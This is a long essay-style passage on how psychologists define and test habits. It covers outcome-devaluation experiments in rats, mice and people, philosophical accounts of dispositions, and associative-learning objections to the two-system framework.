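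Wood et al. reply that whether players press the right key is too crude a measure. A player might feel the pull of the old response, suppress it and then press correctly, so the habit would show up only as a delay. They obtained the unreported reaction times from the three experiments and found that players were slower on incongruent items after the change. The regression coefficient was about 104 milliseconds, which corresponds to an initial gap of roughly 207 milliseconds because Wood et al. coded the two kinds of item as 1 and −1. The gap shrank to almost nothing over the next 36 trials.

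A suppressed habit would produce such a delay, but incongruent items are confusing by design, and players might be slower on them without any habit. Wood et al. acknowledge that the experiments were not an ideal test, since every player had practised every type of item extensively. They also point out that De Houwer and colleagues changed more than the description of the goal. For example, wrong responses now lost points, which gave players a new reason to be careful. In a reply, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) call the reanalysis misleading and report that a finer-grained analysis of the same data supports the goal-directed account. Whatever the reaction times mean, the fruit game is poor evidence for habits, because the conclusion changed when the experimenters devalued something the players wanted.

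### Stale popcorn

The same question arises in an experiment outside the laboratory. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People with a weak habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale. People with a strong habit ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they reported disliking it, and their hunger made little difference. The researchers also served popcorn to people watching music videos in a darkened meeting room on a university campus. There, everyone ate more fresh popcorn than stale, including those with strong cinema habits.

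A second experiment varied which hand people used to eat. Habitual eaters ignored staleness only if they could eat with their usual hand. According to Lumen Learning's *Healthy Habits*, among people using their usual hand, those with weak habits ate about 15 per cent of the stale popcorn and about 30 per cent of the fresh, while those with medium habits ate about 30 per cent of the stale and about 33 per cent of the fresh.

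De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, suggests that the habitual eaters may have had a different goal. People who always eat popcorn at the cinema might feel that an evening there is incomplete without it, so they would put up with the taste. People who seldom eat popcorn would have no such reason. Stale popcorn tastes worse but still completes the experience, so on this reading the researchers devalued the wrong outcome.

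Wood et al. answer that people who valued the stale popcorn would plausibly have said they liked it more, which the participants did not. This is not a strong reply, because people can want something for reasons other than its taste. For example, a wedding guest may find the cake dry and still want a slice.

The two follow-up results are more useful. Both readings can explain what happened in the meeting room, where the usual cues were missing and there was no evening at the cinema to complete. The change of hand is harder for De Houwer's reading to explain, because eating popcorn with the wrong hand completes the evening just as well. A supporter could say that the awkward movement made people notice what they were eating, and that the taste then outweighed the experience. This is possible, but it requires an extra assumption. Someone who thinks the eating was habitual would already expect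 an unfamiliar movement to interrupt it.

The popcorn study also differs from the rat experiments in that it was not an extinction test, so people tasted the stale popcorn as they ate. A strong S-R association might persist through a few bad mouthfuls, but enough of them should weaken it.

### Food that people still wanted

Sometimes the experimenter picks the right outcome but fails to devalue it. In human studies, experimenters often devalue a food by letting people eat their fill of it, but a person who is full may still want the food for later. In one study by Hogarth and Chase, smokers who had just smoked kept responding at high rates to cues associated with tobacco. They knew they would want cigarettes again soon.

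This possibility is central to a dispute about overtraining in people. In 2009, Tricomi and others trained participants for one day or three to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. This was the first laboratory demonstration that overtraining makes people insensitive to devaluation. Three later studies failed to reproduce it: *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, a multi-site study by Pool and others in 2021, and a brain-imaging study by Gera and others in 2023.

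Pool's team then ran a cluster analysis, which groups similar scores together. This produced the split described earlier, in which about two thirds of participants were insensitive to devaluation. Gera's team also found that most participants did not adjust, even after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that longer training adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that most of these people were still pursuing the food. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test, and they could take it home. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish, and others may have pressed keys because they were bored. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with money, which they could turn into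 a loss.

The 107 participants were students who pressed keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to their final payment. The experimenters had already excluded 16 others who could not match the cues to the rewards. Of the 107, 55 completed two blocks of training in a day, and the other 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. The experimenters then announced a crisis and said that getting gold, for example, would now cost participants money. After that, participants could press freely in an extinction test.

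Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money, and the amount of training did not significantly affect the size of this drop. But the Bayes factor favoured the model without a training effect by only 1.62 to 1, which is very weak evidence that training had no effect.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues predicted a single cluster of goal-directed participants but found two, with 71 people in the sensitive cluster and 36 in the "insensitive" one. However, the insensitive cluster held only about a third of participants, compared with two thirds in Pool's study, and most people in it had cut back somewhat on the devalued reward. Their average change was similar to that of the *sensitive* participants in the earlier studies. The cluster also included 24 of the 55 people with little training but only 12 of the 52 with more. Habit should produce the opposite trend, so the more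 likely explanation is that people who had spent longer on the task were less confused by the new instructions.

They also found a flaw in the score that all three teams used for clustering. It takes the change in responding for the devalued reward and compares it with the change for the valued one:

score = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Suppose one person makes 0.3 presses a second for each reward before devaluation, then stops pressing for the devalued reward. This person's score is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. Another person makes 4 presses a second for each reward and drops to 2 for the devalued one, which gives a score of 2. The slow presser has responded completely to the change in value but is much closer to zero, the score that supposedly indicates habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found real participants who never pressed for the devalued reward during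 the test and still ended up in the insensitive cluster.

They then checked whether devaluation had worked less well for people who cut back less, as judged by how pleasant people found the rewards. They used their own data and the original data from the other two studies. The last column of the table gives rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two measures put people in exactly the same order.

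| Study | Method of devaluation | Share in the insensitive cluster | Correlation between effective devaluation and change in responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and others | Eating one snack to fullness | About two thirds | 0.20 |
| Gera and others | Eating one snack to fullness | Most | 0.28 |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | Turning one reward into a loss | About one third | 0.32 |

All three correlations are statistically significant and in the direction we would expect if devaluation had failed. But changes in hunger did not correlate significantly with changes in responding in either food study, so people could become less hungry without losing interest in the snack.

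The correlations are small, though. Squaring them suggests that differences in how well devaluation worked account for between 4 and 10 per cent of the variation in how people ranked. A few pleasantness ratings are a rough measure of what somebody wants, and a better measure might give a higher figure, but these data do not show that *most* of the insensitive participants were still pursuing the food. The fall from two thirds to one third is more impressive, but it comes from comparing different laboratories and different rewards. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not run a group with the old method alongside the new one, which they list as a limitation. Also, people may think more about what they are doing when they are told about a loss than when they are full. The team replies that the experiments that have shown an effect of training on human habits used instructions too.

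Instructions can also fail. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, which compares two tests of human habit, raises the possibility that some late responses to devalued cues are goal-directed, made by people whose view of the outcome had not changed as instructed. Researchers therefore need to check whether devaluation worked for each participant, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend, because pleasantness can fall on average across the group even when it does not change for many people.

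The objection is much weaker against the classic rat experiments, because the reacquisition tests gave good evidence that the devaluation had worked and that it still worked in the box with the lever.

### Could there always be another goal?

A careful experimenter can deal with each of these problems by using enough subjects, testing what the subjects have learned and confirming that the outcome has lost its value. If the behaviour still does not change, habit is a good explanation. But an experimenter can only devalue outcomes that somebody has thought of, and some psychologists believe there is always another outcome that the subject could be pursuing.

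Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits respond to the value of a goal and the chance of attaining it. Habits perhaps respond more slowly than other behaviour, they argue, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. If a habit continues long after its original goal has gone, they think it has probably become attached to a different goal.

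Kruglanski and Szumowska apply their account even to absent-minded mistakes. Someone sets out for the shops and drives to work by accident. The usual explanation is that the familiar car and road triggered the familiar turns. They argue instead that the situation activated the goal of reaching the usual destination, which overrode the goal of going shopping. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, finds this elegant but doubts that it rules out purposeless behaviour. On this account, the situation triggers a goal instead of a response, and it is unclear whether that leads to different predictions.

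Wood et al. make a similar complaint more forcefully. However many goals researchers rule out for a behaviour, somebody could still propose another, so the claim that all behaviour serves goals is impossible to refute in practice. Wood et al. add that goals come to mind very easily as explanations. In one of their studies, coffee drinkers thought that tiredness drove their coffee drinking much more than habit did, but their reports over the following week showed that the two had effects of about the same size.

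The charge is fair against the claim that there must be *some* goal, but researchers can test whether a particular goal, such as completing an evening at the cinema, drives the behaviour. De Houwer accepted this distinction in 2019, writing that researchers should conclude that the behaviour is habitual if further studies do not support the alternative goal. In their 2023 reply, De Houwer and colleagues maintain that Wood et al. dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily.

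Proponents of S-R habits can also explain away contrary results. When behaviour changes after devaluation, as in the fruit game, they can say that the habit was still active but the person suppressed it. This is as hard to refute as an appeal to hidden goals, unless they also specify what observable effect the suppressed habit should have. Wood et al. specified a delay in responding, and proponents of hidden goals need to be equally specific.

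In Kruglanski's own earlier theory, a goal can activate several different ways of reaching it. Wood et al. give the example of a hungry person seeking comfort, who could have pizza, fried chicken or pie. If a hidden goal drives a behaviour, people should therefore switch when a better way of reaching that goal becomes available. A cinema-goer who eats stale popcorn to complete the evening should switch to a fresh tub within easy reach. If they kept eating the stale popcorn, that would be evidence against that goal, and a new explanation would have to explain the failure to switch as well as the eating.

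Researchers can also try to activate a goal and see whether the behaviour follows. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2012) did this with subliminal prompts. According to Wood et al., frequent runners recognised words such as "jogging" faster after a prompt naming a place where they usually ran, but not after one naming their goals for running. Goal prompts affected only occasional runners. In an earlier experiment by Aarts and Dijksterhuis, however, participants made faster judgments about their habitual means of transport when they had a goal of travelling somewhere. Each result bears on a particular goal, and neither excludes every goal.

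A more direct method is to ask people what they expect a response to produce. *A Goal-Directed Account of Action Slips*, by Buabang and others, proposes that people who slip into an old response are pursuing a current goal with outdated information. Over one day or four, participants learned which response to make to each cue and what outcome would follow. The experimenters then reversed two of the arrangements. After longer training and under time pressure, participants made more of the old responses and reported more of the old outcomes. The proposal predicts this, but someone who had just felt inclined to make an old response might also have inferred the old outcome from it.

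Wood and Mazar (2023), in *Habits are not goal-dependent*, reanalysed the data and found cases in which participants correctly repeated well-practised responses while reporting the wrong outcome. If those reports reflect what participants expected when they responded, the expected outcome cannot have selected the response. But the reports may not reflect this, because an expectation might guide a quick response and be gone by the time the experimenter asks about it.

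Animals can't report their expectations, but a hidden goal also doesn't easily explain why overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again when experimenters inhibited their dorsolateral striatum. If the mice had been pressing for some other goal, inhibiting this region must have removed that goal's influence while their interest in the food continued to guide them. It is hard to think of a goal that would be affected in this way.

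## Can a habit be sensitive to its outcome?

Pressing can stay unchanged for reasons other than habit, so outcome insensitivity is not enough to make a behaviour a habit. It could still be necessary, but one clear example of a habit that responds to the value of its outcome would refute the definition.

### Habits that nobody has a reason to break

Most drivers fasten their seatbelts without thinking, and most of them also want to be safe. Wood et al. call this kind of habit "goal aligned". It gives drivers the safety they want, but they do not activate a goal of safety, even unconsciously, each time they reach for the belt. Brushing one's teeth is similar.

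These drivers never stop valuing safety, so we never see whether they would still buckle up if they did. If the criterion concerns only what has actually happened, it can't be used to decide whether their seatbelt use is a habit. Reading the criterion as a conditional in elementary logic creates a worse problem. "If safety loses its value, the driver still buckles up" is then true whenever safety keeps its value, so everything people do for a result they never stop wanting would count as a habit.

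The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had the same difficulty with words like "soluble". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), he proposed that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule does not classify a sugar lump that is never put into water, although most people would call it soluble.

When researchers report that long training produced a habit in rats, they mean that the rats had the habit before anyone made the food pellets repellent. Their claim is about what the rats would do if the pellets lost their value. We can also ask what drivers would do if wearing a seat belt lost its value. Someone who gets into a parked car to make a phone call and reaches for the belt is probably acting from habit, because the belt doesn't make them any safer there.

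Wood et al. also cite less direct evidence. In a 2007 study by Ji and Wood, people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it whether they described their intention as getting to school or as reducing their carbon footprint. Their intentions evidently had little influence, but presumably they all still wanted to go where the bus was going.

### A response that someone stops in time

Wood et al. begin with a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. At the barrier he turns and goes to another entrance. If he had remembered the closure a minute earlier, he would have walked straight to the open door. Anyone watching would then have concluded that his route depended on where it led, even though the familiar path might still have prompted him to go the old way.

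Psychologists therefore need to distinguish habit strength (how strong the learned tendency is) from habit expression (whether it shows in behaviour on a given occasion). Devaluation tests measure expression. *Current limits of experimental research into habits and future directions* (2018) notes that these tests do not directly show whether someone who keeps responding after the outcome is devalued has a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

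Suppose a cue brings an old response to mind 90 per cent of the time for Anna and 30 per cent of the time for Ben. Anna stops the response on 95 per cent of those occasions and Ben on half of them. After devaluation, Anna makes the old response 4.5 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.05) and Ben makes it 15 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5). Anna has the stronger habit, but she looks less habitual than Ben because she stops the response more often.

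A defender of the definition can reply that Anna's behaviour is goal-directed on most occasions, and that her habit is an association in memory that she seldom expresses. That is reasonable, but it concedes that the habit exists while her behaviour is sensitive to its outcome, so insensitivity cannot define the association.

Researchers have looked for other signs of habits that people suppress, for instance by hurrying people. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, a brain-imaging study, found that heavily practised cues produced more activity in the posterior putamen during training than less practised cues. This difference appeared only when the researchers restricted their search to the striatum.

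The test itself may also cause people and animals to suppress a habit. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may quickly switch to goal-directed control if it notices a change between training and testing. Being full could be such a change, so feeding an animal before the test might make a habit harder to detect.

### Learning a response without a reward

*The Law of Recency* (Giesen, Schmidt and Rothermund, 2020) argues that devaluation is not a necessary criterion for habit, because people can acquire habits without any reward. In the first experiment, 30 students saw one of four German words in white letters. A moment later the word turned red, green, blue or yellow, and the student pressed the key for that colour. The word's meaning was irrelevant, but each word appeared twice as often in two of the colours as in the other two. On average, students took 528 milliseconds to respond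 to the frequent pairings and 534 to the rare ones. A second experiment, with 40 students and a ratio of four to one, gave averages of 508 and 517 milliseconds.

The traditional explanation is that repetition gradually strengthened the link between a word and its usual keys. Giesen and colleagues suspected that seeing a word retrieves the person's last response to it. In the first experiment, the word had last appeared in the same colour on 33 per cent of trials with a frequent pairing, but on only 17 per cent of trials with a rare one. Students who retrieved their last response would therefore be faster on the frequent pairings, even if they had learned nothing about which pairings were frequent.

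When the researchers took the last response into account, the estimated advantage of frequent pairings fell from 6.2 milliseconds to 0.6 in the first experiment, and from 8.6 to 0.3 in the second. A related analysis gave Bayes factors of about 7 to 1 in favour of no remaining effect. They call the influence of the last response the law of recency, meaning that doing something once in a situation makes a person more likely to do it the next time. This influence disappeared once the word had last appeared about six trials earlier.

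The students' responses to particular words had earned no reward that an experimenter could devalue. Giesen and colleagues add that if an experimenter attached a reward and then devalued it, any change in the response would show only that rewards can influence it, not that the original learning depended on them. This is a good argument against requiring every habit to pass a devaluation test. But it doesn't provide an example of a habit that is sensitive to its outcome, because a response without an outcome cannot vary with the outcome's value.

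It is also debatable whether the students had acquired a habit. They pressed the keys because the experimenters had asked them to, and they received a chocolate bar or an ice cream voucher if they were fast and accurate enough. Without those reasons they would presumably have stopped pressing. The words affected only how quickly they pressed, by a few milliseconds.

Giesen and colleagues call this a habit because they define habit broadly, as learned behaviour that a stimulus triggers and that has some features of automaticity. They inferred those features from earlier research and the design of the task rather than measuring them. They accept that their explanation may not apply to habits defined by outcome insensitivity.

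### One lever in two chambers

A different problem comes from a 2013 experiment in which mice pressed the same lever for the same food out of habit in one setting but not in another. In *Orbitofrontal and striatal circuits dynamically encode the shift*, Gremel and Costa trained ten mice every day in two chambers, one with black and white striped walls and the other with clear plastic walls. By the end of training, one chamber delivered food after an average of 20 presses, and the other delivered it for the first press after a wait that averaged 60 seconds. The mice earned food at similar rates in both.

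The experimenters then let the mice eat freely for an hour before testing them in each chamber without food. On one day the mice ate the food they had been earning, and on the other they ate a different food that they usually got in their home cages. Eating the earned food reduced pressing in the ratio chamber but not in the interval chamber. However, it reduced visits to the food port in both chambers, which suggests that even in the interval chamber the mice had registered that the food was worth less to them.

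As in rats, damage to the dorsomedial striatum made pressing insensitive to devaluation and damage to the dorsolateral striatum made it sensitive, whichever chamber the mice were in. The contrast between the chambers in undamaged mice may depend on the breed, however. *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions* reports a similar experiment in which normal mice of mixed ancestry were sensitive to devaluation in both settings, though more so on the ratio schedule.

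If outcome insensitivity defines habit, the mouse's lever pressing is a habit in one chamber but not in the other. This dependence on context is acceptable, and S-R theory already implies it, because an S-R association links a response to a particular cue.

But not every difference can count as a different setting. If being full were a different setting from being hungry, a defender could say that any goal-directed mouse has a habit of pressing when hungry and no habit of pressing when full. No observation could then show that an action was not a habit. The setting should therefore include the chamber and its cues, but not the animal's present desire for the food.

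### A habit as a disposition

These examples suggest a better wording. A learned behaviour is a habit in a given setting if it would persist there even if any result it has were devalued, provided nothing intervened. "Would" accounts for drivers who never stop wanting to be safe, "provided nothing intervened" for Anna's self-control, "in a given setting" for the mice, and "any" for behaviours that have no result.

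Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, because it is disposed to break when struck. The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ryle, Goodman and Quine among others, is that the glass would break if something struck it. This analysis faces two well-known kinds of counterexample, and both have counterparts in habit research.

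A fink removes a disposition in the circumstances that would reveal it. The standard example is a live wire attached to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. A devaluation test that delivered the nauseating pellets would act as a fink, because it would weaken the habit the experimenter wanted to detect. An extinction test avoids this because it delivers no pellets.

The other is the mask, which leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. A glass packed in padding is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Anna's self-control masks her habit in the same way.

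Masks and finks can be hard to tell apart in the brain. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) used light to inhibit the infralimbic cortex of mice at the moment of a habitual press. The mice became sensitive again to changes in what pressing produced. The inhibition may have blocked the habit, which would make it a mask, or briefly removed it, which would make it a fink.

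### What counts as an intervention?

The new definition is useful only if we can say what "nothing intervened" excludes. Possible interventions include a warning sign, a friend's remark and an unfamiliar hand, and *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) notes that a complete list might be infinite. *On dispositional masks* (Turyn) adds that even a complete description of the circumstances would not be enough if the laws of nature leave some outcomes to chance.

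A general phrase such as "other things being equal" avoids listing the exceptions but can make the definition empty. Critics say the definition then means only that the glass, if struck, would either break or not break.

If anything that stops an action counts as an intervention, every learned action would be a habit. When pellets have made a lightly trained rat ill, it stops pressing the lever because it no longer wants them. If this change in desire counts as an intervention, the rat would have kept pressing without one, so its pressing was a habit.

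Another of Gremel and Costa's experiments shows how this could mislead a researcher. Shortly before the test, they used a drug to reduce activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The mice then pressed equally for valued and devalued food even in the ratio chamber, where untreated mice pressed less after devaluation. The drug may have revealed a masked habit. Alternatively, the mice may have been unable to use the food's new value and acted on the old one, in which case their pressing was still goal-directed.

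Perhaps only external interference should count. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses an analysis on which an object has a disposition if it would show that disposition when "nothing external were to interfere". This analysis correctly implies that the lightly trained rat has no habit, because its loss of desire is internal. But Anna's self-control is internal too, so her habit would no longer count as one.

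Some philosophers would accept that result. *Unfinkable dispositions* argues that nothing inside an object can remove or block its dispositions in this way, which would mean that someone who reliably stops a response is not disposed to make it. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* suggests that internal interference may be possible for some dispositions but not others. Turyn gives drunkenness as an example of an internal state that interferes with a person's capacities. This seems right, since a drunk pianist has not lost the ability to play.

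We could also say that the habit belongs to only one part of Anna, so that her self-control is external to it. Turyn similarly distinguishes a glass, which is disposed to break when dropped, from the combination of the glass and its bubble wrap, which is not. But we can see where the glass ends and the wrapping begins, whereas to find the relevant part of Anna we would have to assume that she has something like an S-R association.

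Manley and Wasserman's account avoids the troublesome clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations where something strikes it. A habit would then be a behaviour that persists in enough of the situations where its result has lost value. Researchers could estimate that proportion by testing people when they are tired, distracted or alert. This definition also allows for degrees of habit.

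This approach requires no assumption about S-R associations, but we have to decide which situations to include and how to weight them. If Anna stays alert in most of them, she will still seem less habitual than Ben. To correct this, we would have to give more weight to situations in which her self-control fails, which raises again the question of what counts as an intervention.

A causal model offers a more precise approach. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, analyses dispositions with equations that state how each variable depends on others. A very simple model of this kind for habits, in which every variable is either 0 or 1, would be

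response = max(*a*, *v*) × (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is 1 if the cue activates the response by a route that does not depend on the result's value, *v* is 1 if the animal expects the response to produce a result it wants, and *c* is 1 if something blocks the response. Devaluation sets *v* to 0, and "nothing intervened" means *c* is 0, so the response then equals *a*. When the cue has brought the old response to Anna's mind, *a* is 1, and she would make the response if she did not block it. If we ignore any weak habit the lightly trained rat may have, *a* is 0, and the rat stops pressing although nothing has blocked the response.

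The clause now has a definite meaning, and *a* need not be an S-R association. It could also be retrieval of the last response from memory, as Giesen and colleagues propose. This partly answers De Houwer's objection that a definition of habit that mentions S-R associations confuses what researchers want to explain with one possible explanation of it. But we still have to assume that some route from cue to response bypasses the value of the result. Without *a*, we could not distinguish blocking a response from no longer having a reason to make it. The repaired definition therefore classifies a behaviour as a habit exactly when that route is active, and persistence after devaluation is evidence that the route is active.

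## Objections from associative learning theory to the two-system framework

If a habit is a behaviour driven by a route that bypasses the value of its result, researchers need evidence that animals have such a route. The dual-system framework holds that this route is an S-R association, which strengthens with practice, and that devaluation reveals when it has taken over from the R-O association. Several learning theorists accept that animals form associations but doubt that behaviour divides so neatly between these two kinds, or that devaluation shows which kind controls it.

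### Two responses, two foods

In the mid-1980s, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on two responses that each earned a different food, then gave them an aversion to one of the foods. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both responses, so each rat served as its own control. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reports that even after extensive training, the rats cut back in extinction on the response that had earned the food they now disliked.

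If practice alone turned actions into habits, these rats should have had two of them. Watson and colleagues see a difficulty here for anyone who wants to apply the animal work to people, who form habits while surrounded by alternatives. (Turner and Balleine have since reported insensitive responding in a task with two responses.)

The rats often kept working a little for the food they now disliked, and some researchers took this as a sign of habit, but Eder and Dignath doubt it. A rat might press the lever to find out whether it still delivers nothing. Its aversion might also be incomplete, because it has to eat the food and then become ill to learn the aversion, and it may start refusing the food before that learning is complete.

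An incomplete aversion can make rats appear to have a habit when they have none. The invented rats pressed 10 times a minute normally and 4 times after devaluation. In the model in which response strength is *I* × *g* + *h*, these rates give *g* = 6 and *h* = 4 if devaluation reduced *I* from 1 to 0. But if the pellets kept 40 per cent of their value, *I* fell only to 0.4, and the same rates give *g* = 10 and *h* = 0, which means the rats had no habit.

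Incomplete devaluation could also explain why Adams's overtrained rats became insensitive to devaluation, since long training might have made the treatment less effective while leaving the R-O association intact. An overtrained rat has eaten hundreds of pellets while hungry and healthy, and a few bouts of illness may not outweigh that experience. Adams's follow-up is consistent with this, because rats that received many of their pellets free also became insensitive.

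In 1995, Dickinson and others tested a related idea with a gentler treatment. They let rats eat the pellets when not hungry, so that the rats could learn how little pellets are worth on a full stomach. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that this affected pressing after modest training but not after extended training. A second study found that the difference came from the overtrained rats' greater experience of eating pellets while hungry, not from their extra practice at earning them. In a third study, however, overtrained rats did respond to the treatment.

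The reacquisition tests count against the simplest version of this explanation, since they showed that Adams's overtrained rats had acquired the aversion. Still, an aversion could be strong enough to make a rat reject a pellet in its mouth but too weak to affect its behavior when it only remembers one.

### A cue that signals which action pays

A rat that presses a lever only when a light is on could have an S-R habit, but the light could also control pressing in other ways. Colwill and Rescorla (1990), in *Evidence for the hierarchical structure of instrumental learning*, distinguish three things the rat could have learned. The light might trigger pressing directly, as in S-R theory. It might make the rat expect food, and that expectation might prompt the press. Or it might signal that pressing now produces food. In this last case, usually written S:(R-O), the light is associated with the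 whole relation between response and outcome.

To find out whether rats can learn relations of the third kind, they used two cues, two responses and two foods, arranged like this:

| | Response 1 earned | Response 2 earned |
|---|---|---|
| During cue A | Food X | Food Y |
| During cue B | Food Y | Food X |

Each cue accompanied both responses and both foods, and each response earned both foods. A rat that had learned only pairs, such as "cue A goes with food X" or "response 1 produces food X", would have had no basis for treating the four cue-response combinations differently. After an aversion to food X, such a rat might respond less overall, but it could not choose the right response for each cue. The rats instead held back from a response specifically during the cue that had signalled that it would earn food X.

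Another of their experiments tested whether a cue works simply by making the rat expect food. Sixteen rats poked their noses into a hole to earn food during a light or a noise, and between these signals the same food came free. By the end of training, food arrived about 1.25 times a minute during the signals and twice a minute without them, so the signals predicted less food than their absence did. The rats then learned, with no signals present, to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for the other. When the signals returned in an extinction test, each initially increased the response that had earned the same food more than it increased the other response. With sucrose, for example, the rates were 7.3 and 5.9 responses a minute, against 3.9 with no signal. The difference between the two responses disappeared before the session ended.

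Colwill and Rescorla describe their effects as modest and concede that each has another interpretation. In the four-cell experiment, for instance, a rat might treat pressing in the light and pressing in the noise as two separate actions, each with its own R-O association, which would explain the result without a hierarchy.

Supporters of two systems can accommodate S:(R-O) learning fairly easily. Behaviour based on it changes when the outcome loses value, so the devaluation test correctly classifies it as goal-directed. But supporters can no longer infer an S-R association merely from a cue's control over a response.

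### Cues that keep working after the food is spoiled

Pavlovian learning creates a harder problem because, in practice, whether devaluing the food separates Pavlovian responses from habits depends on which response the researcher counts. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, give the usual view that Pavlovian responses tend to change directly when the food changes in value. On that view, devaluation would distinguish them from habits.

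When a lever appears shortly before food, regardless of what the rat does, some rats approach the lever and others go to the food cup. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that devaluing the food, by letting the lever-approaching rats eat their fill of it before a test, made no clear difference after limited training. After extended training, it reduced their responding at the lever, so more training had made this response *more* sensitive to devaluation. In the same test, they touched the food cup more often when the food was devalued, so an experimenter who counted only food-cup visits would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who counted only lever contacts.

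The method of devaluation matters too, as experiments on Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer illustrate. A subject first learns that two cues each precede a different food, and separately learns a response that earns each food. When one of the cues then appears with both responses available, the subject usually favours the response that earns the food the cue predicts. An S-R association can't explain this preference, because the subject had never made the response while the cue was present.

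Eder and Dignath describe an experiment of this type in which rats acquired an aversion to one of the foods. The rats worked less for that food overall, but its cue still increased their responding as much as before. One explanation is that the cue reminds the rat which food is coming but not what that food is worth. If so, the rat's behaviour involves a representation of the outcome but is partly insensitive to its value. This makes it difficult to infer an S-R association from outcome insensitivity, since the insensitivity can occur without one.

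In people, a stronger devaluation treatment can stop a cue from increasing responding for a devalued outcome. Eder and Dignath describe volunteers who earned red and yellow lemonade, one of which the experimenters later spoiled with a foul-tasting additive. When participants had to drink what they earned after each block of the test, the cue for the spoiled lemonade no longer increased responding for it. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the cue lost its effect in the first block but regained it in the second. Eder and Dignath conclude that insensitivity is not built into habits and depends on the system that controls them. Anyone who replies that this cue-driven responding was never a habit needs some way besides devaluation to distinguish the two.

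### Does practice make the habit stronger?

The dual-system framework predicts that S-R associations strengthen with practice, and Adams's overtraining result was its best behavioural support. Later attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results.

*Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to show that more practice makes people's responses habitual. In the first, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to cancel an electric shock to one wrist or the other. One group had two trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants that no more shocks would come there. If practice had built a habit, the group with more training should have kept pressing the now useless pedal more than the other group, but it did not. A version with loud noises also failed, as did a task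 with rewards and two repetitions of the 2009 snack experiment that had originally shown the effect.

Too little practice is a more plausible explanation than small samples for the later team's failure to find the effect, at least in the shock task, where 33 trials with each signal took only about a quarter of an hour. The 2009 experiment had 31 participants in total, while the later team aimed for at least 24 in each group, which would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect roughly half as large.

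Rats don't always become insensitive either. Garr and colleagues reported in 2021 that rats with extended training on ratio schedules still pressed less after devaluation, and that their sensitivity seemed if anything to have grown. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested separate groups of rats after 2, 8 or 16 days on the same interval schedule and found that only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. Adams would have expected the loss of sensitivity by day 16, but not the insensitivity on day 2, because those rats had had the least practice and, on the standard account, goal-directed control comes first.

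Insensitivity can also develop quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever slid into the box. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within a few more. The amount of training therefore seems to matter less than the conditions of training.

None of this proves that S-R associations fail to grow, since devaluation tests measure only the expression of habits, and a habit might grow without being expressed. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* argues that if more training does not make people less sensitive to devaluation on these tasks, then psychiatric patients' insensitivity may reflect weak goal-directed control rather than strong habits. But if an S-R association can grow while sensitivity stays stable, then an occasional loss of sensitivity is weak evidence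 of that growth.

### A different box, or an unexpected food

The psychologist Mark Bouton and colleagues asked whether an insensitive rat has lost its knowledge of what pressing produces. They trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, but sensitivity returned when they tested the rats in a different box. In another experiment, published in 2020, an unexpected food had a similar effect in the original box.

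The predictability of a reward also affects whether a habit forms. When a signal always led to a reward, rats came to respond during it whether or not they still wanted the food. When only some presentations of the signal led to a reward, they stayed goal-directed after a similar amount of training. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their own behaviour once its result is thoroughly predictable, and more again when something surprises them.

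On this view, practice adds an S-R association without erasing the R-O association, so it does not convert an action into a habit. The S-R association dominates in the context where the rat learned it, unless something unusual happens. Experiments on overtrained mice support the same reading, since inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum restored their sensitivity to the outcome. Bouton's results are still compatible with two kinds of association, but they imply that a devaluation test shows which one controls behavior in a particular context at a particular time. Testing the same rat in a different context may give a different result.

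### A reply based on rates

Perez and Dickinson defend the two systems by turning Dickinson's 1985 idea about rates of pressing and food into a mathematical theory. In this theory, goal-directed strength depends on the correlation the animal has recently experienced between these rates, not on the amount of practice or the type of schedule in themselves.

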